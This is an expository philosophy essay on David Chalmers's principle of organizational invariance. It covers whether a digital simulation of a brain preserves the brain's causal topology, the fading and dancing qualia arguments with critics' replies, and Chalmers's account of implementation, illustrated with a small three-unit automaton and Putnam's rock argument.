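# Organizational Invariance and Whether a Digital Simulation Preserves a Brain's Causal Topology

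## What does the principle of organizational invariance say about a simulated brain?

In the philosophy of mind, organizational invariance is the thesis that two systems have the same experiences if their parts affect one another in the same pattern, at a fine enough level of detail, whatever the systems are made of. The philosopher David Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, defends the thesis, extends it to most other mental properties, and applies it to computers. He argues that a machine that simulated a brain closely enough would share the brain's pattern of cause and effect, and so would have a mind.

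Some critics think that a mind needs more than the right pattern, living tissue for instance. Others deny that the computer has the pattern at all, because it fetches numbers from memory, does arithmetic on them and writes the results back, which looks nothing like neurons exciting and inhibiting one another. People often confuse the two objections, but someone can accept either and reject the other.

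Chalmers's article is much older than its publication date suggests. He wrote it in 1993 and posted it on his website, and one part, on what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation, appeared in *Minds and Machines* in 1994. The *Journal of Cognitive Science* didn't print the whole text until its fourth issue of 2011, though authors often cite it as 2012. The Brains Blog announced three consecutive special issues, with four submitted responses, eight invited ones and a later reply from Chalmers. The exchange continued into 2012. Chalmers added one footnote but otherwise left the text unchanged, so the commentators were responding to an argument that had been in circulation for almost twenty years.

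### Causal topology

The central notion is causal topology, which Chalmers defines as the pattern of interaction among a system's parts, regardless of what the parts are made of or how the connections between them work. He compares it to the topology of a graph, which stays the same when you bend the lines, but causal topology concerns how the parts affect one another over time.

Suppose three neurons form a ring, and each fires if the neuron to its left fired a moment earlier and otherwise stays quiet. We could replace them with three electrical relays, or with three people who each raise a flag whenever the person to their left has just raised one. The materials differ, but all three rings have the same causal topology, because what each part does next depends on the same neighbour in the same way.

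An organizational invariant is a property that survives every change that preserves causal topology. Chalmers lists five kinds of change:

- moving the system in space;
- stretching, distorting, expanding or contracting it;
- replacing sufficiently small parts with others that do the same local job, such as a silicon chip that gives the same outputs as a neuron for the same inputs;
- replacing the links between parts with links that keep the same pattern of dependence, as when an engineer swaps a mechanical link in a telephone exchange for an electrical one;
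- any other change that leaves the pattern of interaction among the parts as it was.

Whether the principle covers a digital simulation depends almost entirely on the catch-all at the end of the list. Replacing neurons with chips and axons with wires is an easy case. A simulated neuron is a harder one, because it consists of stored values and the operations that update them. Critics of simulation doubt that a brain can be converted into that form without changing its pattern of interaction.

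Most properties are not organizational invariants. An airplane on the ground can have the same causal topology as it had in the air, but it is not flying. If someone replaced the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal while preserving its causal topology, eventually nothing would break down food or extract energy from it, so digestion would stop. A tube of toothpaste is no longer one if somebody squashes it into a sphere or fills it with peanut butter. Flying depends on height, digestion on chemistry, and being a tube of toothpaste on shape and contents, none of which are part of causal topology.

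A system also has more than one causal topology, because one can divide it into parts more or less finely. At a very coarse grain, a brain is two hemispheres that influence each other, and many mindless things share that organization. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, therefore includes the grain in his principle of organizational invariance, which holds that, given a conscious system, any system with the same functional organization at a fine enough grain has qualitatively identical experiences. "Functional organization" here means much the same thing as causal topology. One specifies it by listing a number of components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the inputs and the previous states of all the components. The grain is fine enough if it determines how the system is disposed to behave, and Chalmers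 expects the level of neurons, or perhaps a coarser one, to be enough for a brain. He adds that the two systems must be in corresponding states at the time. Otherwise, his sleeping twin would count as sharing his organization without sharing his experiences.

### Which mental properties the principle covers

Chalmers divides mental properties into two kinds and argues for the invariance of each in a different way. Psychological properties, such as learning, belief and perception, are defined by their causal roles. Phenomenal properties, such as the redness of a red patch as someone sees it or the feel of a headache, consist in what it is like to have them.

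The claim about psychological states is fairly easy to defend if one accepts an analysis of belief that Chalmers credits to David Armstrong and David Lewis. On this analysis, to have a belief is to be in a state that certain inputs produce, that interacts with other states in certain ways, and that leads to certain behaviour. It follows that a system with the same causal topology as a believer's brain also has the belief, because it has a state that plays the same role.

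Chalmers acknowledges that invariance is harder to establish for phenomenal properties. He thinks a causal role probably can't define what a headache feels like, so he argues from thought experiments in which silicon chips gradually replace a person's neurons. In the footnote he added in 2011, he claims only that the right organization brings experience with it as a matter of natural law, as mass brings gravitation. He leaves open that under different laws the same organization could have existed without experience. Coherently imagining an unconscious duplicate of a brain is therefore not enough to refute him.

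One exception is for properties that depend partly on the brain's surroundings, such as knowledge. A woman may know that there is a kettle on the stove, but if her brain were in exactly the same state in a kitchen with no kettle, she would not know it. On some accounts, what a belief is about also depends on the environment. Chalmers concedes this and claims only that causal topology accounts for whatever the brain contributes. A simulated brain with no kitchen around it might know nothing about kettles, but the same would be true of a biological brain in that position.

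### The argument in steps

To get from the principle to a computer, Chalmers needs a formal object that a computer can run. He uses the combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), an abstract machine whose state is a list of component states, each with its own rule for updating. A physical system implements such an automaton when its causal structure mirrors the automaton's formal structure. With that in hand, his argument for the simulated brain comes to this:

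1. Mental properties, apart from what the environment contributes, are organizational invariants.
2. Some CSA specifies the brain's fine-grained causal topology.
3. Any physical system that implements this CSA has that causal topology.
4. A suitable digital simulation of the brain implements this CSA.
5. So the simulation has the brain's causal topology, and with it the brain's mental properties, apart from what the environment contributes.

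The conclusion follows if the four premises are true, and every one of them has opponents.

Biological naturalists reject step 1 because they hold that consciousness needs a biological substrate that computers lack. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, counts Peter Godfrey-Smith, Ned Block, John Searle and Anil Seth among them, and complains that it is often unclear which property of animals is supposed to matter, and why. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad also rejects step 1 in *The Causal Topography of Cognition* (2012), a commentary on Chalmers, but he does not require a biological substrate and allows that something synthetic and very unlike a brain might feel. He suggests that feeling could be a dynamical property, like heat, that a system has because of its physical processes and that no program can guarantee.

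Step 2 assumes, as Chalmers openly states, that each part of the brain has only finitely many states that affect the other parts. He thinks this is likely because no biological function could realistically rely on infinite precision. Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* gives reasons for doubt. Neural function may involve continuous electromagnetic fields, the exact timing of events as well as their order, and transmitters such as nitric oxide that diffuse freely through cell membranes instead of staying at the synapses. These possibilities don't show that a finite list of components must fail, but they do suggest that the list might have to go well below the level of the neuron.

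Step 3 is close to true by definition. A CSA description specifies a system's parts, the states each part can be in and how the parts interact, and in Chalmers's view causal topology is nothing more than that. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a part. Seth reports Derek Shiller's worry that, with enough freedom in how we divide a system into parts, we could find the functional organization of a brain, for a moment, in a bucket of water. Shiller proposes restricting what counts as a part, and he doubts that current neural network models meet the restrictions.

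Step 4 says that the simulation implements the automaton. It is hard to judge apart from step 3, because Chalmers needs a single standard for implementation that makes both steps true. If the standard is loose, practically any running simulation will meet it, but so may the bucket, and we could then infer little about what causes what inside the machine. A strict standard makes step 3 safe, but it is doubtful whether an ordinary computer would meet it.

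### The hurricane

The best-known objection to this view is that we have no more reason to expect a computer model of a mind to be a mind than to expect a model of a hurricane to be a hurricane. Chalmers attributes the objection to Searle, Harnad and many others, and people still raise it. In an interview with Big Think, Seth pointed out that it does not hold for everything, since an algorithm that plays chess is actually playing chess. But however detailed a simulation of the weather becomes, it never gets wet or windy inside the computer.

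Chalmers accepts that a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane, and he offers a test to explain why. A simulation can reproduce a property, rather than merely represent it, if the property is an organizational invariant. Being a hurricane is not an invariant, because a hurricane requires wind and air, and the same is true of digestion and temperature. Playing chess is plausibly an invariant, which would explain Seth's contrast. If mental properties are also invariants, a simulation with the right causal topology actually has them, and the comparison with the weather fails.

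This is a good answer to the objection as people usually state it. The weather example shows that some properties do not carry over to a simulation, and Chalmers can say which ones and why. But he writes that a simulation will share the causal topology of the system it models if it is "appropriately designed", and he does not specify the design at that point. He does describe running a program as a physical process, in which circuits and voltages affect one another much as neurons do. He thinks even slips of paper shuffled according to rules would work, provided there is a symbol for every neuron, because the interactions among the slips would then mirror those among the neurons.

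Harnad denies this. He agrees that a working computer is a physical system with its own causal structure, but insists that it is "the *wrong* causal structure". When a computer simulates the solar system, its hardware executes an algorithm, but no planets move and nothing exerts their gravitational pull. The computer mirrors the solar system only formally, by which he means that one can systematically interpret its symbols as standing for things in the solar system. In the same way, the equation *x*² + *y*² = *r*² captures the structure of a circle without being round.

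Harnad makes two objections, which are not equally strong. The first is that the computer obeys different physical equations and involves different forces. This is true, but causal topology deliberately leaves out forces, and a relay differs from a neuron in the same way. If this difference meant that the computer did not share the brain's causal topology, then a silicon chip that replaced a neuron would not preserve it either, and we would be back at step 1 of the argument. Harnad's circle example does not help him much either, because a running computer, unlike an equation on a page, goes through a long series of states, each of which causes the next.

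His other complaint is more serious. If the stored numbers correspond to planets or neurons only because somebody reads them that way, then the pattern exists only in the reading, and the machine lacks the target's causal topology even in Chalmers's thin sense. Chalmers's test cannot settle this, because it only sorts properties by whether they go along with causal topology. We can apply it to a simulation only once we know that the simulation has the topology. In his reply to the hurricane objection, Chalmers assumes that it does, as part of appropriate design.

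Andreas Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle of organizational invariance is a conditional: if a system has the same fine-grained organization as a conscious one, then it has the same experiences. The principle doesn't establish that a simulated brain has that organization. One could accept it and still believe that the laws of nature allow only neurons, glia and the like to have the organization that consciousness requires. The principle also doesn't imply that a system without the brain's organization lacks experiences. If a digital simulation turned out to lack the brain's causal topology, Chalmers's argument that it has a mind would fail, but it would take a further argument to show that it has none.

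## Why think that experience depends on causal organization?

Direct intuition is little help in deciding whether the principle of organizational invariance is true. Ned Block imagined the people of China passing signals to one another in the pattern of a brain's neurons, and thought it bizarre that a group mind would result. Searle doubted that water pipes could be conscious, however cleverly arranged. Chalmers replies that a hundred billion neurons give rise to consciousness, even though that seems just as strange.

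In his 1995 paper he tries to get past this stand-off with two thought experiments in which silicon chips replace a person's neurons. In both, he supposes that the principle is false and works out what would happen to the person's experience during the replacement. He argues that the results are so implausible, as accounts of what would happen under the actual laws of nature, that we do better to accept the principle, though he doesn't claim that they are contradictory.

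### Fading qualia

"Qualia" is another word for phenomenal properties. Suppose a silicon machine, which Chalmers calls Robot, had his functional organization but no qualia, because silicon was the wrong material. We could then get from Chalmers to Robot in small steps:

1. Replace one neuron with a chip that does the same local job. Tiny transducers turn the electrical signals and chemical ions that arrive into a digital signal, the chip computes on it, and the result goes out again in electrical and chemical form.
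2. Replace a neighbouring neuron as well. The two chips can now communicate over an ordinary digital connection, so they no longer need transducers between them.
3. Carry on in the same way with larger and larger groups until no neurons remain. If glial cells, the brain's supporting cells, also play a part in the organization, replace them too.

The system stays connected to a body throughout, and at every stage it behaves exactly as Chalmers would. At a basketball game, it would exclaim over the players' bright red and yellow uniforms. But experience is vivid at one end of the series and absent at the other, so it must disappear either all at once or gradually.

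If experience disappeared all at once during gradual replacement, swapping a single neuron could eliminate a whole field of experience, and putting the neuron back would restore it. Chalmers objects that this would require a sudden break in the laws of nature unlike any found elsewhere, and that any particular point for the break, such as 25 or 50 percent replacement, would be arbitrary. Even when a small cause has a large effect in a nonlinear system, the affected quantity passes through the values in between. Mogensen is less troubled by experience switching on and off, since some evidence suggests that ordinary experience comes in discrete frames, with gaps that nobody notices.

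If experience faded by degrees, there would be someone like Joe, who is about halfway along the series. Where Chalmers sees bright red uniforms, Joe sees tepid pink ones. Joe hears the roaring crowd as a distant rumble, and feels only the mildest twinge where Chalmers would have a throbbing headache. Yet he still describes the uniforms as vivid and complains about the noise. If how a system functions determines what it judges, Joe also sincerely judges that his experiences are intense.

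Experience fades in ordinary life too, such as when someone falls asleep, but the person's functioning changes with it. Joe's functioning hasn't changed. He can still tell apart every shade that Chalmers can, and he reasons as well as ever, but if his experience has faded, he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds it much more likely that Joe's experience never faded. In that case, it never began to disappear, and Robot is conscious too.

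### Dancing qualia

Even if the fading argument succeeds, it shows only that Robot experiences something. Robot might still see blue where Chalmers sees red. The argument can't exclude that, because the systems in between could see slightly shifted colours while still experiencing every distinction they claimed to experience, so they would not be badly wrong about anything.

Chalmers therefore uses a different series of steps. He supposes that experience changes from red to blue between the brain and its silicon duplicate, and compares the systems in which 10 percent of the brain is silicon, then 20 percent, and so on. Red and blue are too far apart for every step to be unnoticeable, so at least two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences. One of them is Chalmers, looking at a red apple, and the other is Bill, who sees the apple as blue. They differ physically only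 in a circuit that makes up at most a tenth of the brain. The circuit is made of neurons in Chalmers and chips in Bill.

Chalmers then imagines that a copy of Bill's silicon circuit is installed in his own head as a backup, with a switch that determines which circuit affects the rest of his brain. Both circuits receive the same inputs, so their states stay in step. When someone flips the switch, Chalmers becomes in effect the same system as Bill, so the apple should turn blue before his eyes. Flipping the switch repeatedly should make the colour change back and forth. But his functional organization is the same as it would have been if nobody had touched the switch, so he doesn't exclaim, hesitate or judge that anything has happened. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that a rational person paying full attention could miss such a change.

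The switch is limited to one-tenth of the brain because, if it replaced half, we might say that it had created a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with the present one. With this limit, the argument can't exclude very slight differences, such as one between dark red and a slightly darker red, which could add up from steps too small to notice. Chalmers is willing to concede these, though he thinks it would be odd if small inversions were possible and large ones weren't.

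Speed is another loophole, and it matters more for computers because a simulated brain might well run at a very different speed from a living one. A circuit that ran far faster or slower than a brain's neurons could not replace any of them, so the experiment works only if we first adjust one system's speed to match the other's. Strictly, this leaves open that a change of speed could alter experience, though Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to do this when nothing else could.

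He also warns that anyone who accepts dancing qualia can't rule out that they are happening to us now. The molecules in our neurons change constantly while the neurons go on doing the same job. If experience depended on more than function, the colours we experience might be changing too, and someone who accepts dancing qualia can't reply that we would notice. I don't think this should worry a biological naturalist much, because a neuron remains living tissue when its molecules are replaced, but not when a chip replaces the whole neuron.

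### What the arguments assume

The two arguments share three assumptions:

- it is possible to replace a neuron with something that has all the same effects on the parts around it;
- if we do this repeatedly, the system's functional organization stays constant, and so do the subject's behaviour and judgements;
- a rational, attentive subject is not badly wrong about their own experience.

If the subject's judgements stay the same, and those judgements are broadly accurate, then the experience must have stayed the same too.

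Searle denies that judgement has to stay constant. He imagines a patient whose brain is gradually replaced with silicon. When doctors hold up a red object, the patient wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice say that he sees something red. He correctly judges that his experience is shrinking, but he can't control what he says.

Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's brain could produce these new thoughts. The remaining neurons are doing what they did before, when they supported thoughts about basketball, and Searle would hardly want to say that the chips were now thinking about going blind. If panic and amazement could arise without any change in how the brain functioned, thought would not depend on the brain at all. I find this convincing against Searle's version of the story, but it leaves the assumption about accurate judgement open to challenge, because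 Chalmers must then say that nothing could ever lead Joe to correct himself.

### Would the subject notice?

The set-up guarantees that the subject will report no change, whatever happens to his experience. Mogensen points out that Joe can't notice his experience fading if noticing is a kind of cognitive processing fixed by functional organization. But then it isn't clear why his failure to notice should surprise us. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, makes this point against replacement arguments generally: the causes of the person's reports would produce the same reports whether or not consciousness remained, so we should perhaps expect introspection to fail in this situation. Chalmers says that if someone installed the switch in his head, he would report a constant shade of red and become even more convinced of his view, but on Schwitzgebel's reasoning, he should not become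 more convinced.

Chalmers, though, bases the fading argument on a generalization from experience rather than on Joe's report. The generalization is that conscious beings can usually judge their own experiences accurately unless something is wrong with them. He knows of apparent exceptions, such as people with blindness denial, who believe they can see when they probably have no visual experience. But he says their belief-forming mechanisms are impaired, while Joe's are working as well as anyone's.

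According to Mogensen, Block disputes the diagnosis because the processes Joe uses to introspect are misfiring completely, and it is natural to call that a pathology. Chalmers can reply that these processes function exactly as they do in a healthy person, but this assumes that anything that functions the same is healthy, when the question is whether something other than function has gone wrong. Mogensen finds Block's objection understandable, but he also thinks something about Joe is plainly bizarre and would not be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

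Another weakness of the generalization is that all the people it is based on have had brains made of neurons. We could extend it to Joe if the material made no difference to introspection, but anyone who thinks that material matters to experience may well think that it matters to introspection too. The argument will not force them to change their mind, but they have to accept that someone could lose most of their experience and still talk about it sensibly, without any fault that a psychologist could find.

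How implausible such a mismatch between experience and judgement is depends partly on neuroscience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argued that if what passed from the back of the brain to the front stayed exactly the same, it would not be at all absurd for introspection to miss a real difference in experience. A commenter on the post defended Chalmers, who had called this implausible but not contradictory. That is fair, but the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's theory holds that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience, even when the subject can't introspect or report it. If Lamme is right, healthy people can have experiences that their judgements don't reflect, which makes the mismatch less implausible.

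### A change of experience and an experience of change

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) argue in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* that Chalmers confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. They agree that it would be implausible for one subject's colour experiences to switch back and forth unnoticed, but deny that the thought experiment leads to this.

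They imagine a man called Bob with a silicon copy of his visual cortex and a switch that connects either the original or the copy. With the original connected, the whole system is CarboBob, who sees a red apple. With the copy connected, it is SiliBob, who sees a blue one. Flipping the switch replaces one system with the other. Their experiences differ, but it doesn't follow that either system experiences the difference, just as two people in neighbouring rooms can see walls of different colours without either seeing a wall change colour. Talk of colours dancing before "my eyes" makes it easy to imagine a single viewer, somewhere in the unchanged part of the brain, who watches what each cortex displays.

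Van Heuveln and colleagues set aside the objection that Bob is obviously one person throughout, because they think it is as reasonable to count people by their material as by their organization. They ask only whether the newly connected system experiences a change, and they give two reasons to think that it does not. The first is that remembering a colour probably reuses some of the mechanisms for seeing it, and these are in the cortex that the switch has just replaced. SiliBob therefore remembers the apple as blue, and it looks blue to him now. The second is that his physical state is just what it would have been if he had been connected all along. In that case there would have been no change to experience, so he experiences none now.

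Chalmers's limit of one-tenth suggests a partial reply. Most of us would say that a person survives the replacement of a tenth of their brain, especially if they go on remembering and caring about the same things. If so, one person saw red a moment ago and now wrongly remembers seeing blue. That is still a serious error about one's own experience, but it is an error of memory, which is much less shocking than being wrong about a colour one is looking at. I think van Heuveln and colleagues have weakened the argument a good deal, though they don't claim to have shown that its conclusion is false.

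Their objection doesn't apply to fading qualia, because Joe is wrong about his present experience, and his error doesn't depend on comparing it with an earlier one. In 1995 Chalmers presented dancing qualia as the more powerful argument, but Mogensen notes that by 2010 Chalmers considered fading qualia stronger.

### Neither fading nor vanishing

Mogensen's own reply to the fading argument is that experience might neither fade nor suddenly disappear, the two possibilities Chalmers considers. Suppose consciousness is a certain pattern of activity in a brain, so the same pattern in silicon would not count. "Brain" is a vague word, and as chips replace neurons there will be stages at which it is indeterminate whether the system still has one. It will then be indeterminate whether Joe still has his original vivid experience, and he will have no fainter experience in its place.

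Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage it is unclear whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. In the same way, Joe never clearly has a tepid pink experience that he mistakes for a bright red one. Chalmers had already denied relying on the sort of reasoning that "proves" a single grain of sand to be a heap. Mogensen accepts this, but objects that Chalmers overlooks the possibility that it could be indeterminate whether Joe is conscious at all.

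The reply needs a further assumption if the chips replace all of the visual neurons first. Joe would then presumably go on hearing and feeling but have no visual experience, and he would be wildly wrong to say that he saw the game. To avoid this, Mogensen assumes that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. The neurons for hearing would then not be enough on their own for an experience of sound, so Joe could not lose the visual part of his experience and keep the rest.

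Both assumptions are controversial. Chalmers, like many philosophers, has the intuition that there are no borderline cases of consciousness, but he accepts a form of holism, with some caveats, which puts him in an awkward position. People who reject holism because they favour a local theory like Lamme's have less reason to trust introspection. Mogensen has described how someone could believe that consciousness requires neurons without having to believe in anybody like Joe, but he hasn't shown that it does require them.

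### Could a chip do everything a neuron does?

All of this assumes that the chips work. Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that a part's function limits what it could be made from, and that philosophers have been too optimistic about how many materials could do the brain's work. A simple switch is easy to copy in another material, but neuroscientists have found over the last forty years that a neuron does much more than a simple switch.

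Schwitzgebel points out that the lengths of a neuron's branches affect the timing of its signals, and that small differences in timing can have large consequences. Its membrane contains tens of thousands of ion channels, which respond in various ways to various chemicals. Nearby glial cells and substances in the blood also affect the neuron, and many of its internal changes build up over time without immediately causing it to fire. Citing Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith, he concludes that probably only another biological neuron could replace a neuron this exactly.

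Chalmers replies to objections of this kind that the principle is only a conditional, so it would hold even if they were right. This protects the principle but does little for anyone who wants to apply it to computers. Conceding the objections also weakens the case for the principle, since it is harder to draw a lesson from Joe if the laws of nature rule him out. Chalmers adds that gradual replacement must be possible between some pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary for the principle to hold only for those. But if the only workable substitutes for neurons were other living cells, it would not be arbitrary to suspect that experience depends on life.

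The difficulty is more severe for a chip in a living brain than for a complete simulation, because the chip has to release real chemicals into tissue at the right moment. A simulation can represent a chemical as a stored number, so the question becomes how much biological detail the model must include. But the argument that such a simulation would be conscious relied on brains that were part tissue and part chip, so a defender still has to address those cases.

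Schwitzgebel concludes that the replacement argument fails, because we could not trust the final report and because the replacement is probably impossible. But he doesn't infer that consciousness requires neurons. He points out that the universe contains about a trillion galaxies, and that it would be strange luck if Earth were the only place with conscious beings. If there are others, they probably don't share our neurobiology down to the finest detail, in which case consciousness can't depend on that detail. This is a different reason for thinking that the material matters less than it seems to. As Schwitzgebel acknowledges, it doesn't show that computers could be conscious, because conscious life everywhere might still share some crucial feature that silicon chips lack.

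### From many chips to one processor

If all these objections fail, we know that a brain of silicon chips, each replacing one neuron, would have the same experiences as the original.

That result would not by itself apply to an ordinary computer running a simulation. In the silicon brain, each neuron has its own chip with its own state, and the chips send physical signals to one another along the same routes that the neurons used. Chalmers suggests elsewhere that each component of a formal model should correspond to a distinct physical region of the system that implements it, although he allows that there may be alternatives. The silicon brain meets this condition. A conventional computer may have one processor that works out each neuron's next state in turn, and no part of it takes the place of a single neuron as each chip did.

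The thought experiments can't be used to settle whether this difference matters. They concern what happens to experience when functional organization is stipulated to stay the same, but here the doubt is whether it does stay the same. Chalmers proposes extending the series by replacing the chips with homunculi, who gradually take over one another's jobs until one of them does everything from written records. But he says that the argument works only if the causal organization survives the merger. Proponents of integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies consciousness with the cause-effect structure that a physical system specifies for itself, reject the principle of organizational invariance in any case.

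The replacement chips work digitally, just as the computer does. Each chip can run a program to work out what its neuron would do, and its inner workings make no difference at the level of neurons as long as it sends the right signals to its neighbours. The trouble arises when a single processor runs the program for all the neurons, because the signals between them then become steps in the program too.

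## When does a physical system have the causal structure that a formal model describes?

Whether a single processor that updates every simulated neuron can preserve the brain's causal topology depends on what it takes for a physical system to implement a formal model. Chalmers defines implementation first for a very simple kind of machine and then for the combinatorial-state automaton (CSA).

The simple machine is a finite-state automaton (FSA). It has finite sets of internal states, inputs and outputs, and a table of rules that gives the next state and the output for each combination of state and input. A turnstile is an example. A locked turnstile unlocks when someone inserts a coin, and locks again after someone pushes through. The table also has to cover cases where the state doesn't change, such as when someone pushes a locked turnstile.

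According to Chalmers, a physical system implements a finite-state automaton (FSA) if there is a mapping *f* from the system's states, inputs and outputs to the automaton's that works for every rule in the automaton's table. For a rule (*S*, *I*) → (*S′*, *O′*), whenever the system is in a state that *f* maps to *S* and gets an input that *f* maps to *I*, this must reliably cause it to enter a state that *f* maps to *S′* and give an output that *f* maps to *O′*. The mapping *f* can map many physical states to the same formal state. For example, a locked turnstile stays locked on a cold day, even though its atoms are moving more slowly.

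This definition doesn't refer to meaning. Chalmers points out that a device could implement a table of random rules that no one could sensibly interpret as being about anything. This is part of his answer to Harnad's worry that the computer's structure exists only in somebody's reading of the symbols. An engineer can test whether a chip works properly by checking what its states cause, without knowing what the program is for.

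### States with parts

A finite-state automaton (FSA) is a poor description of a brain because an FSA's states have no parts. We could name every total state of a brain and list which state follows which, but the resulting table would not represent individual neurons or show which ones affect which others.

A CSA's state is a list of components, [*S*¹, *S*², …, *S*ⁿ], each with a finite number of possible values. A component's new value can depend on the whole old list and on the inputs. To show that a physical system implements a CSA, we have to divide it into elements that correspond to the components, map the states of each element to the values of its component, and check that the transitions match as before. Chalmers's "natural requirement" of distinct physical regions, or some alternative to it, limits how we can divide the system.

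Here is a CSA small enough to check by hand. Three units, A, B and C, can each be on (1) or off (0). All three update at once, using the old values:

- A′ = C, so A comes on if C was on;
- B′ = A and not C, so B comes on if A was on and C was off;
- C′ = A or B, so C comes on if at least one of A and B was on.

The network has five dependencies. In the drawing below, an arrow means that one unit helps to turn another on, and a bar means that it keeps the other off:

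```
C ───► A
A ───► B
C ───┤ B
A ───► C
B ───► C
```

With three units there are eight possible states, written here in the order (A, B, C), and so eight transitions:

| Old state | New state |
|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | (0,0,0) |
| (0,0,1) | (1,0,0) |
| (0,1,0) | (0,0,1) |
| (0,1,1) | (1,0,1) |
| (1,0,0) | (0,1,1) |
| (1,0,1) | (1,0,1) |
| (1,1,0) | (0,1,1) |
| (1,1,1) | (1,0,1) |

If the network starts at (1,0,0), A goes off because C was off, and B and C both come on because A was on, which gives (0,1,1). The next state is (1,0,1), and the network stays there.

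We can recover the dependencies from the table by changing one unit at a time. If we switch C on in (1,0,0), the next state is (1,0,1) instead of (0,1,1), so both A and B depend on C. B affects C only when A is off, so to find that dependency we have to compare states where A is off. The state (0,0,0) stays as it is, but (0,1,0) leads to (0,0,1).

Suppose an engineer builds the network from three relays. Each relay is a separate object that the engineer can set independently of the other two, and all eight combinations lead to the right successors, so the relays implement the CSA. They also implement an FSA with eight unstructured states and the same eight transitions, but that is a much weaker claim, because a device could implement the FSA without having three parts. It would only need eight kinds of total state that followed one another in the right order.

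Chalmers adds that when a component's rule depends on only a few other components, we can require the physical component to depend on only those few as well. The state of C's relay should then determine what A's relay does next, whatever B's relay is doing.

### Putnam's rock

In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton (FSA) that has no inputs. If he is right, and implementing the right computation is enough for having a mind, then a rock has a mind. Searle similarly claimed that someone could interpret his wall as running the word processor WordStar.

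Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's argument roughly as follows:

1. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because electromagnetic and gravitational radiation keeps altering it.
2. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and let *s*₁ be the set of total states it passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to *s*₇.
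3. Choose an automaton that alternates between two states, X and Y. Say that the rock is in X if it is in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and in Y if it is in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆.
4. The rock then goes through the sequence XYXYXYX, just as the automaton's table requires.

The method works for any automaton without inputs. We get our network's run from (1,0,0) by counting the rock's states during the first minute as (1,0,0), those during the second minute as (0,1,1), and all later states as (1,0,1).

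Chalmers argues that the rock does not make the transitions in the right way. Many people want to reply instead that "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇" is not a natural physical state. Chalmers avoids this reply because he wants it to be an objective matter whether something has a mind, and he doubts that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could rule out such states.

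One failure is that even the transitions that do occur depend on the rock's surroundings. If conditions had been slightly different at 12:01, the rock might have ended up in a state that was neither X nor Y. Putnam argued that an omniscient being who knew the rock's state in one minute and its surroundings throughout the next could work out that the rock would be in the right state in that next minute. Chalmers objects that letting the being know the surroundings comes close to giving it the answer.

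The transitions that do not occur are a bigger problem for Putnam's mapping. A run from (1,0,0) uses only three of the eight rows in the network's table. The mapping doesn't assign any state of the rock to (1,1,0), and if we picked a rock state at random, we would have no reason to expect it to lead to (0,1,1). The relays would go to (0,1,1) if someone set them to (1,1,0), even if nobody ever does. Chalmers thinks Putnam has matched one trace of the automaton, the sequence of states on a single run, and ignored the rest of its structure.

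Chalmers therefore requires a counterfactual to hold for every row of the table: if the system were in X, however it got there, it would go to Y. Putnam had considered a different counterfactual, that the rock would not have gone to Y if it had *not* been in X. He dismissed it because its truth depends on which imaginary situations are most similar to the real one, and that is vague. Chalmers's version needs no measure of similarity. The transition only has to be lawful, just as gravity acts between any two masses at any time.

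### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows how to repair Putnam's argument by assuming that the rock contains a clock and a dial. A clock here is any part that reliably goes through a long sequence of different states whatever happens around it, and a dial is any part that stays in whichever of many positions someone puts it in. These two parts are enough to implement every inputless FSA, with all the counterfactuals that Chalmers requires.

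Here is how it works for the eight-state FSA that corresponds to our network:

| Dial position | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 | Tick 5 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,1,0) | (0,0,1) | (1,0,0) | (0,1,1) | (1,0,1) |
| 2 | (1,1,0) | (0,1,1) | (1,0,1) | (1,0,1) | (1,0,1) |
| 3 | (1,1,1) | (1,0,1) | (1,0,1) | (1,0,1) | (1,0,1) |
| 4 | (0,0,0) | (0,0,0) | (0,0,0) | (0,0,0) | (0,0,0) |

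Every state of the network appears somewhere in the table and is always followed by the right state. If the dial were in position 2 and the clock at its first tick, the device would be in a state that counts as (1,1,0), and it would reliably go to one that counts as (0,1,1). The only remaining problem is that the clock could run out of states, and Chalmers assumes that it never does.

Chalmers accepts the result and concludes that inputless FSAs are the wrong kind of model for a mind. The only structure such an automaton has is that its states form one or more sequences, which may join and which end in a cycle, and a system with a clock and a dial already has that much structure.

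If the automaton takes inputs, its next state can depend on the input as well as on its current state. A clock that ticks the same way whatever the input then no longer implements it. But Chalmers shows that a system that also records every input it receives still meets the definition, provided its outputs are right. Each history of inputs leaves the system in a different state, and we can label that state with the one the automaton would have reached after the same inputs.

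Suppose one machine always outputs zero, and another does too, but first does a long calculation to find out whether its input is prime. If we attach a dial and a recorder to the first machine, it implements the second machine's finite-state automaton (FSA), even though nothing in it tests for primes. Chalmers says that people who behaved alike would implement the same FSAs as long as they carried video cameras and had dials in their pockets. If minds depended only on FSAs, how a person worked inside would hardly matter.

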